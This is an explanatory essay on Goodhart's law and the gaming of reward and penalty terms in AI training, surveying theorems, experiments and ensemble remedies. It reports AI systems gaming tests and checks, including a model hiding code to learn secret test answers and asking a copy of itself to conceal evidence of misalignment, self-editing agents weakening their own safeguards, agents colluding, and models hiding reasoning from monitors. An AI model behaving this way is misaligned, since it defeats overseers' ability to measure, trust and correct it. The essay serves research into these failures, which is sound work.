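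One of their examples is a system that recommends online content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

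Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement each at 1, and diversity and well-being each at 7, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, true value rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The agent keeps going because its own objective is still rising. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. A guidance term that adds diversity to the objective would help, even though it still leaves out well-being. If revenue, engagement and diversity have the same weight, each ends at about 5.8, for a total of 17.3.

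The loss in this example has a floor, because the sum of squares makes very negative values of an attribute as expensive as very positive ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns worlds in which lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others. They prove that true value then ends up below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes, provided that two conditions hold:

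- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level of value.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Suppose two attributes share a fixed budget, so that raising one by a unit lowers the other by a unit, and an attribute at level s contributes −e^(−s) to true value. With both at zero, the total is −2. If the agent optimises only the first and raises it to 5, the second falls to −5 and the total falls to about −148. At 10, the total is about −22,000. With each unit the agent shifts from the second attribute to the first, people gain less from the first and lose more from the second.

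In such a world, extending the penalty to one more attribute doesn't remove the danger if another remains uncovered. But this rests on two demanding assumptions, that the agent keeps optimising indefinitely and that it can reduce an omitted attribute without limit. A recommendation system can damage a community, but people can stop using it or switch it off long before the loss becomes unlimited. The content example, with its temporary gain and limited loss, is probably closer to most current systems, and a partial guidance term was worth having there.

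Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies. One is for the agent to hold every attribute omitted from its objective fixed, so that any gain on the objective would be a real gain. Side-effect penalties aim for this ideal, but it requires the agent to protect things the designer could not list.

People could instead update the objective at regular intervals. They would choose which attributes to include by comparing how much each adds to true value with how much of the shared resources it uses. At the start of the content example, another unit of resources adds seven times as much true value when used for revenue or engagement as when used for the other two attributes, so the original objective is the right one. By the time all four attributes reach 5, that advantage has gone, and the designers should stop the agent or change its objective. Updates guarantee an improvement only if the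 agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it may destroy things for a tiny gain, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off at once. People must also know which attributes matter most at each moment, and the agent must not interfere with the updates.

The third remedy combines the other two. The agent holds unmentioned attributes fixed, while people keep changing the objective so that the agent trades the attribute that matters least for more of the one that matters most. This eventually reaches the best possible state, at least in the model.

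Even an objective that includes every attribute can fail if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that leave out some attributes. It then extends their model to objectives that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. In its example, a restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet the agent's best plan may sacrifice satisfaction completely for cheap meals.

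The content example shows how much the weights matter. If the objective includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, revenue ends at 9.9 and the others at about 1 each, for a total of 12.8. This is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being. Similarly, if a guidance term has too small a weight, the agent gives up nearly all of the protected attribute even though it is in the objective.

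Naming every attribute in the objective limits the damage if the attributes can vary only within fixed bounds. Cross and colleagues prove that such an objective can then push true value no lower than the worst state on the Pareto frontier. In the content example, that state puts everything into a single attribute and is worth 10, half the maximum. Without fixed bounds, the loss can be unlimited. In the fixed-budget example, an objective that adds the two attributes but gives the first slightly more weight keeps rising as the first increases and the second decreases, while true value falls without limit.

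### Why true reward rises before it falls

In the content example, optimising the wrong objective was good for people at first and bad for them later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this pattern in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using the same space of visit counts, where policies are points and reward functions are directions. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat walls. Training moves the policy through this shape, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

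If the proxy and true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction inside the shape also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a wall, it slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Optimising a proxy can raise true value at first and then lower it. Suppose a sales agent can vary its honest effort x, between 0 and 1, and its pressure on customers y, between 0 and 3. Both sell products equally well, so the proxy is x + y. Pressure does harm, so the true value is x − 0.5y. The gradients of the proxy and the true value are about 72 degrees apart. Starting from zero, training raises effort and pressure together until both are 1, and true value rises from 0 to 0.5. Effort can't go any higher, so training then raises only pressure, up to 3, and true value falls to −0.5.

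Adding a penalty of 0.8 per unit of pressure changes the score to x + 0.2y and reduces the angle between the score and true value to about 38 degrees. True value now peaks higher, at 0.9, when effort reaches its maximum and pressure is only 0.2. But the score still rises slowly with pressure, so an agent that trains for long enough ends at the same true value as before, −0.5. Only a penalty weight above 1 changes where training ends. The light penalty would therefore seem to work well if the designer stopped training near the peak, but to do nothing if the agent trained fully.

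The walls also explain why strong optimisation is riskier. Karwowski and colleagues show that the policy gains less proxy reward per unit of distance as it meets more walls. Its path turns further from the proxy's direction, so each new turn is more likely to reduce the true reward. This decline is less likely if the angle between the two rewards is small. Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to derive a rule for stopping training early.

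To estimate how often the decline occurs, they generated simple environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random worlds with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then found the policy for each proxy at different levels of optimisation pressure. As the pressure increased, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

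This is good evidence that the effect is common, since it appeared in every kind of environment even though nobody designed the proxy to fail. The percentage is a poor guide to real training, because it depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards and counts any decline after the peak, even a slight one. Their algorithm also comes very close to the best policy for each objective, which training large neural networks rarely does. That should make their agents better at gaming the proxy than comparable agents in practice, although small grids offer few loopholes.

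These experiments all used errors in the reward rather than a separate penalty. The geometry applies to both, because a penalty summed over steps only changes the direction of the score.

### How far unlimited optimisation resembles training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use results like these to argue that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They describe training as minimising a sum of two terms, one for performance and one, with weight λ, that favours well-behaved solutions. This is the same form as a task objective with a guidance term. They then argue in four steps:

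1. Training never exactly reaches the best model for the objective, because networks, data and computing time are all limited.
2. The objective never exactly matches what the developer wants.
3. Under strong optimisation, gaps of this kind can make further progress on the objective harmful.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where that point lies, so developers should set a limit before they reach it.

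The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the first does little to support the conclusion. An agent may be safer if it does not fully maximise a faulty objective. Maier and colleagues themselves suggest stopping training early or limiting the model's size, and both increase the errors listed in their first step.

The third step depends on mathematical results about the gap between proxy and goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur, similar to the result on heavy-tailed errors for KL penalties. The proofs assume that the gap is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption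 and finds that optimisation can become harmful when the gap is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, whereas under independence the same combination only makes it useless. When the gap is light-tailed, the proxy stops tracking differences in the goal among the highest-scoring options, but the goal still improves, so the paper calls this case benign.

Maier and colleagues concede that these results hold only for particular families of distributions, but they call the harmful form a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves out. This argument is a reason for concern, but it isn't a measurement. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that looked mostly light-tailed, though the tests measured the rewards and not the errors. Many rewards also have a maximum, such as a juror's belief or the share of software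 tests passed, and a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. A bounded reward can still be gamed, as in the example of the four plans, where no number is larger than 10. The tails determine whether a loss can grow without limit, but a designer also has to worry about much smaller losses.

Their fourth step supports caution but doesn't establish how much is needed, because nobody can tell whether a proposed limit is safe without knowing where the danger point is. A developer with an expensive but trustworthy measure, like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, can still watch for the decline as it begins. This works if the decline is gradual and reversible. Maier and colleagues worry most about agents that come to resist correction, for which a late warning might be no use, but that case requires further assumptions about how such agents behave.

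Cross and colleagues examine the same worry for tests. In their setup, researchers deploy an agent only if its values pass a test of similarity to human values. In one version, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent may disagree with people about at most a fraction β of them. If people regard no state as perfect and β is large enough to allow a single disagreement, an agent can pass the test and still be catastrophic, meaning that it brings about the state people like least as its power grows without limit.

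Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent that agrees with people on the first three but values the crash at 1 disagrees in only a quarter of cases, yet it crashes the trains because it values that setting most. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so a single bad setting becomes a smaller fraction of the total. They also prove that in worlds that vary continuously, a catastrophic agent can pass the test no matter how strict it is, because its values can match human values everywhere except in a narrow spike at the worst state.

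A penalty with a loophole has the same structure. Suppose that one plan in a million is as harmful as the crash and the penalty misses it. A designer who checks 100,000 random plans has a 90% chance of missing the harmful one. An optimiser that draws 1,000 plans and takes the best has only a one in a thousand chance of finding it, while one that draws ten million almost certainly will. The penalty passes the same test in both cases, but its safety depends on how many plans the optimiser draws.

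As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, they prove only that such agents exist, and the one they construct is not very natural. Estimating how likely such an agent is to arise would require knowing which errors training tends to produce. Their optimiser searches the whole world and always finds the highest point, whereas neural network training mostly follows slopes and could easily miss a narrow, isolated spike. Training is more likely to find a loophole that rewards small steps towards it, as when a persuader invents one minor fact, scores well and invents more. The proofs are therefore a good reason not to trust a term merely because it passed random tests, but they give no estimate of how often a trained agent will find a loophole.

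### Cheating by current agents

Skalse and colleagues describe a study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built faulty rewards in nine settings and found that agents learned to exploit them in five. Skalse and colleagues also note that the true reward can drop suddenly. In several published experiments, it rose along with the proxy and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Recent language models find loopholes even when no one has trained them on a deliberately faulty reward. In the chess example mentioned at the start, Maier and colleagues report that models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often cheated once they had inferred that they couldn't win by legal play. The sales agent similarly turns to pressure when honest effort can't achieve any more.

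The clearest recent measurement comes from METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

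METR detected more cheating in one model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

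The estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Even the lowest figure depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, because any cheating attempt it missed counts as a success.

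METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.

Sol's behaviour is evidence about gaming task scores, and the chess experiment and the nine faulty rewards also concern the task. METR did not add a guidance term to Sol's objective, and its rule that detected cheating counts as failure affected Sol's marks but not its training. There is less evidence about agents gaming a penalty, and it comes mostly from simpler settings. In one case, vase-rescuing agents put the vase back on the belt. In another, a language model in training could get the reward by giving a stock final answer, with little increase in KL divergence.

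There is no reason to expect a penalty to be safer than a reward, because an optimiser works on the combined score and can raise it through a loophole in either. A model that can find the hidden tests for a programming task could probably also find out what a conduct monitor checks. Researchers have not yet measured, on the same scale, whether it would do so as often.

Penalising a model for visible bad reasoning can teach it to hide that reasoning while continuing to misbehave. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's written chain of thought. METR is also somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more serious misbehaviour. But the incidents OpenAI reported included Sol trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

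METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misconduct, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. In the four-plan example, a designer who sees the measured penalty fall from 5 to 0.5 can't tell from that number whether the agent has become more honest or moved from plan B to plan C. METR thinks telling these apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release evaluations don't provide.

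## Guidance in agents that change themselves

Many agents now edit parts of themselves. They write notes for later tasks, revise their own instructions or rewrite the program that runs them. A sales agent that does this could weaken its guidance by deleting the instruction not to lie, which changes the guidance term. It could also stop recording its phone calls, which removes evidence the term relies on, or loosen the rule that decides which edits to keep, so that later edits pass more easily. An edit meant only to save time or raise a score may do any of these by accident.

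### When an agent would keep its goals

A capable agent would arguably protect its guidance. With λ = 1, plan A from the earlier example scores 6 and plan B scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent follows A. Suppose it considers deleting the penalty from its code. The edited agent would follow B, which scores lower than A under the current objective, so the agent rejects the edit.

The result depends on how the agent judges the edit. By the edited agent's own objective, B is worth 10, and the agent would accept. It would also accept if it looked only at the recorded score, because the record would show 10 once the penalty was gone. The argument therefore needs four conditions:

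- The agent judges every edit by its present objective.
- That objective concerns what happens in the world, not a number that the agent can overwrite.
- The agent can predict how its edited self would behave.
- Edits to the acceptance rule have to pass the same test as any other edit.

Even under these conditions, the agent keeps its objective, including its faults. If it has found plan C, whose harm the penalty mostly misses, its successors will go on choosing C. The theorems on gaming suggest that we are unlikely to find an objective without such faults.

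Small prediction errors also add up. If each edit has an independent 1% chance of undermining the guidance, the guidance has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 edits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, deals with prediction errors by rewriting its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. But a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't prove that everything a successor proves in the same system will be true. The practical difficulty is worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove whether a change to a real AI system will help. For example, giving a coding agent another tool may help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

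A theorem links a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, to Schmidhuber's design. According to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the theorem states that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true "metaproductivity" would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Metaproductivity is how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Real systems can only estimate it, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the method an approximation to the ideal. Because metaproductivity concerns capability, the theorem gives no assurance about how an agent will behave.

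Current systems don't meet the four conditions. A language-model agent has no explicit objective to check an edit against, and it can't reliably predict what the edit will do. Developers usually accept edits based on test scores.

### Testing edits instead of proving them

Zhang and colleagues built their system on such tests. A coding agent rewrites its own Python code, while the language model inside it stays fixed. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks and enters an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Versions with higher scores are more likely to produce the next ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20%.

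This acceptance rule does not cover conduct. The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments, monitored the changes and kept the selection program out of the agents' reach. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour. But in a separate experiment, they used the same process to reduce hallucination, where a model makes things up, and scored agents with a check on their output. One agent raised its score without fixing the problem, by changing its output so that the check could no longer detect it.

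The agent didn't need to alter the check or the selection program, because the agent's own code produced the evidence that the check used. Zhang and colleagues suggest, among other things, making part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest, but that part is little use as an evaluator if the agent controls its inputs.

A bad edit can also outlast whatever caused it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a working agent and its own method of rewriting. Some tampered test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which help confirm that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote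 insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests. Pu and colleagues add that when an agent changes its method of improvement, developers also need to reassess the safeguards on later edits. In the studies they reviewed, evaluations of such changes focus more on gains in capability than on whether constraints survive.

### Learning from success alone

An agent's conduct can change without the agent rewriting any code. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, changed only the record of past results that a model sees in its prompt. They wanted models to use a programming tool on hard mathematics problems. A model lost 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and gained 1.2 for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool on a hard problem is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct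 answer by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy problem that the model can solve anyway, using the tool loses an extra half a unit for no gain.

They trained one version of a small Qwen model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They trained another by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.5 for using the tool. That bonus is a guidance term, but it applied only during training. The table shows results on hard problems before and after the models had gone through five easy ones.

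| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Five easy problems were enough to undo the training. The models learned something that was right for those problems, then applied it where it was wrong. Han and colleagues also conclude that the trained models ended up less accurate than the untrained one, but this is less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of only about 157 problems, so gaps of 1 and 5 points could easily be due to chance.

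In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. Each colluder gained 20% of its capital if enough agents colluded and lost 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore has a positive expected return whenever it is more likely to succeed than fail, and a single success can convince an agent that this is the case. When four colluders were enough, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough, but when six or eight were needed, early failures drove it down, often almost to zero.

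Training held up better in a bargaining game where one group of agents had to push a number up and the other had to push it down. Over six rounds, agents trained by DPO to keep to their roles rarely departed from them, while untrained agents and GPT-4.1-mini did so increasingly often. The experiments therefore show that experience can quickly override training, especially when breaking the rule is rewarded early, but not that it always will.

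Tool use and made-up games do not closely resemble real misconduct. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. An assistant first did five ordinary tasks. It received feedback on whether it had completed them, and could save what it learned in its operating instructions, memory procedures or reusable tools. It then did five more tasks, each with a safe solution, but could no longer save anything. A copy that had saved nothing did the same tasks. The feedback never mentioned safety, so the edits served only the task objective.

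Across three models and 720 tests, the assistants that had edited themselves completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unedited copies. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of tests. The unedited copies never did, because the researchers chose tests that the unedited assistant passed, then reworded them to find cases where only the edited one failed.

The results for every version of the tests the researchers tried are more informative. Edited assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and unedited ones failed 833 (24%). Even this gap probably overstates the difference in ordinary use, since the search was meant to find such cases. It is still good evidence that self-editing can cause failures, because they could often trace a failure to a particular kind of edit.

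Tools were the riskiest place to save a lesson, with failures in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, instead of by default. Edited instructions often failed because a new rule containing a word like "always" overrode an older safety rule.

Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from edited tools, where the reasoning may look harmless because the fault is in the tool's code.

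### A penalty on drift

*SAHOO* proposes measuring how far an agent has moved from its starting point and stopping it if it moves too far. The test used the language model Qwen3-8B. In each cycle, the model answers a question, the system evaluates the answer, and the model gets a new prompt to improve it. Only the prompt changes between cycles, so the process is closer to revising an answer than to rewriting an agent.

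The Goal Drift Index compares the current answer with the original one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each component is meant to run from 0 (no change) to 1. The meaning component is the distance between numerical representations of the two answers. Distribution measures how far recent answers as a group have moved from the earlier ones. Structure covers features such as length and lists, and vocabulary covers how often each word appears. The weights come from a small calibration set in which people marked answers that had drifted.

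The process stops when drift exceeds 0.44. It also stops if quality has barely changed for three cycles, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, if an answer satisfies none of its constraints, or after a maximum number of cycles, usually 15 to 20. The constraints include writing valid code and not inventing facts.

The paper reports results for 189 tasks, 63 of each kind.

| Tasks | Quality before | Quality after | Gain | Average drift | Violations |
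|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident claims. The constraints held only where a program could easily check them. Average drift on the truthfulness tasks stayed well below the threshold, so the index gave little warning of these violations.

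The formula helps to explain why, since a change in meaning can add at most 0.38 to the index, below the threshold of 0.44. An answer on an unrelated subject would typically have a meaning component of about 0.5, so it would add only about 0.19. Correcting a wrong answer counts as drift just as much as spoiling a right one. The rule on constraints is also weak, because an answer that invents a fact but meets a single other constraint doesn't stop the process.

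The paper includes no run without the safeguards. It says that such a run would probably have shown more drift, but without one there is no way to tell whether the safeguards had any effect. The penalties for violations are only text in the next prompt, which lists the broken constraints and asks the model to fix them, so no number enters an objective and the model may ignore the request.

Some of the figures conflict. The paper says in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in others that about 91% did, but it gives the same count, 173 out of 189, for both. It reports a total of 3,780 cycles, which would mean every task ran for 20 cycles, yet it says tasks converged after about 9 on average. The reported gains may be real, but these figures are too inconsistent to support claims about long-term stability.

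The paper gives a formal condition for stability. If each cycle turns an expected drift of D into L(D + μ), where μ is the average gain in quality, drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L) as long as L is below 1. With L = 0.9 and μ = 0.02, it settles at 0.18. But the paper doesn't measure L, and a limit on this kind of drift would not guarantee a limit on misconduct.

The paper acknowledges that the drift index can't reveal faults in the original behaviour and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. Penalties for leaving a reference policy also can't reveal faults in the original behaviour. The index may therefore be useful as an alarm for accidental changes, but it isn't a secure guidance term.

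### Selection among agents

Agents can also change without editing themselves if people copy the versions that do well and drop the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* models this process. In each generation, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and only the copies that chose that action reproduce.

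Suppose the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and the rule 20% of the time. A copy that always does the task has the best chance of a reward, at 80%. But if every copy does so, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share f of the copies does the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

where m is the number of new copies that each successful one produces. This is highest at f = 0.8, the same share as the rewards. The growth lost at any other f equals the KL divergence between the reward frequencies and the agents' choices. At f = 0.9 the loss is about 0.044 a generation, so after 100 generations the population would be only about 1% as large as the best one.

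This result depends on all the copies facing the same outcome. If each copy faced an independent outcome, always doing the task would be best. Selection in the model also favours whatever the environment rewards, right or wrong. If evaluators miss a violation 5% of the time and reward the task instead, selection favours agents that commit it 5% of the time.

Agents in the model can learn by counting how often each action earned a reward in each situation. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times, and people rewarded it for following the rule every time. If it then moves to a test environment that rewards only the task, it takes 100 more encounters before it does the task at least half the time. But if someone checks one decision at each encounter, the first violation is more likely than not to appear within 12 encounters. After 1,000 encounters with people, a violation rate of one half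 takes 1,000 more encounters, and the first violation is likely within 37. The time to reach that rate therefore grows in proportion to the earlier training, while the time to the first violation grows only with about its square root.

An agent that forgets is much easier to corrupt. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome, seven encounters are enough to reverse its behaviour, however long its earlier training. Han and colleagues' models, which changed after five easy problems, look more like this agent than like one that counts every outcome, though the forgetting agent was not designed to describe them.

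Experiments with small neural networks suggest that the training method matters too. A network that learned to predict which action would earn a reward, and kept reviewing its whole history, came close to matching the reward frequencies. Networks trained by reinforcement learning instead moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often. Since developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, the matching result may be weak evidence of what that training produces.

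The alternative to learned conduct is a prohibition that no experience can change. In a modelled situation where people never reward the task, a learning agent that starts with no preference violates the rule 4.5 times on average over 139 encounters. A learning agent that starts as if it had already seen 10,000 cases in favour of the rule violates it 0.014 times on average, and an agent with a prohibition never does.

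If the designer is wrong and people reward the task 5% of the time, the prohibition wipes out the population after 20 encounters on average. The strong starting preference is almost as bad. With it, a deployment of 100 copies has a 0.1% chance of lasting 139 encounters, compared with 92% for agents that started with no preference. These figures depend on the harsh assumption that an unrewarded copy leaves no successors. In practice, a developer can usually correct a rule that makes an agent wrongly refuse a task, so a prohibition is less harmful than in the model, provided that the agent can't edit the rule itself.

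## Ways to make a guidance term harder to game

In the four-plan example, the agent chose plan C because the penalty counted only 0.5 of its 8 units of harm. Suppose the designer adds a second penalty model that agrees with the first on plans A, B and D but counts all of C's harm. If the designer always uses the higher of the two penalties, C scores 9 − 8 = 1 at λ = 1, and the agent chooses D, the best of the four plans.

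### Cautious scoring

Cautious scoring uses the least favourable judgement from an ensemble, a group of models that judge the same thing. This is the highest figure for a penalty and the lowest for a reward. A milder version takes the average and subtracts a margin that grows with the models' disagreement.

Here are three reward models' scores for three answers, with half the variance as the margin:

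| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Fools one model | 15, 3, 3 | 7 | 3 | −9 |
| Fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools one model above the good answer. Both cautious rules correct this, but no rule in the table rejects the answer that fools all three models.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that cautious training on existing data can worsen reward hacking when a model later trains on its own new answers. Part of its explanation is that a policy maximising an ensemble's mean score quickly finds answers that some, but not all, of the ensemble's models score too highly.

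Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a copy of Gao and colleagues' set-up, where a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In one version they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, to roughly match how often human raters disagree.

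When the researchers drew up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the best score, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation. The plain mean did, but only with the mislabelled data. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline in gold reward, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and its performance suffered.

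These results probably overstate how much ensembles help. The labels came from the gold model and contained only random errors, so there was no consistent human bias for all five models to learn.

Using the highest penalty from several models also produces more false alarms. If each of five models wrongly flags 5% of harmless acts, independently of the others, about 23% of harmless acts will be penalised. Running five models takes more compute too. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. But models that share most of a network are likely to share its mistakes.

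### Errors that every model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied where shared mistakes come from. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five separate fine-tuning runs from each. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but on two of the tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

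Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both beat single models. But both kinds of ensemble still allowed some gaming. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote too much, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats. Every model in the ensemble made the same kind of error, so the policy could exploit it. Taking the ensemble's lowest score generally did worse than the other rules they tried, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments.

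Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. Suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is the same for every judge and u is that judge's own independent error. With J judges,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

If Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 4, the error has a variance of 5 with one judge, 2 with four and 1.04 with a hundred. More judges cannot bring it below 1. Disagreement depends only on u, so it gives no information about the shared error, and neither does any other analysis of the scores. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 3 points better and the judges were right. A designer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell these cases apart.

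Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can gain from the errors. If an optimiser picks the best-scoring of K answers and the errors are normally distributed with variance v, that answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, not counting any error shared by all answers. For K = 1,000, the limit is 8.3 points with one judge, 5.3 with four and 3.8 with a hundred.

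In one experiment, four real judges were worth only about as much as 1.5 independent ones. In another, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges chose among them. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. Ranking answers by their mean score selected a right answer for 12 problems, while using the lowest score or a disagreement penalty selected one for 13 problems each, a difference too small to be evidence that caution helps. The evidence for using several judges instead of one is better, since panels of five chose a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

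### Stopping early and capping rewards

A designer can also keep a flawed score and limit how hard the agent optimises it, as KL penalties and quantilizers do. Karwowski and colleagues use a geometric account of Goodhart's law to derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the score and true value. True value can't fall while training moves in a direction less than 90° − θ from the score's direction, so training stops when that angle exceeds 90° − θ.

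In the earlier sales example, where effort helps customers and pressure harms them, θ is about 72°, so the threshold is 18°. Once effort reaches its maximum and only pressure can rise, training moves at 45° to the score's direction. The rule therefore stops training while true value is at its peak of 0.5 (0.9 with the light penalty on pressure), instead of letting it fall to −0.5.

The rule works well only if the bound on the angle is both correct and tight. If the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 40°, the threshold becomes 50° and training continues to a true value of −0.5. If the bound is too loose, training stops too early. Suppose pressure helped customers, so that true value was x + 0.5y, where x is effort and y is pressure. A designer who knew only that the angle was below 72° would stop at a true value of 1.5, when 2.5 was available. Nobody can calculate the angle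 without knowing the true value, and even the direction of training is hard to work out for a large neural network.

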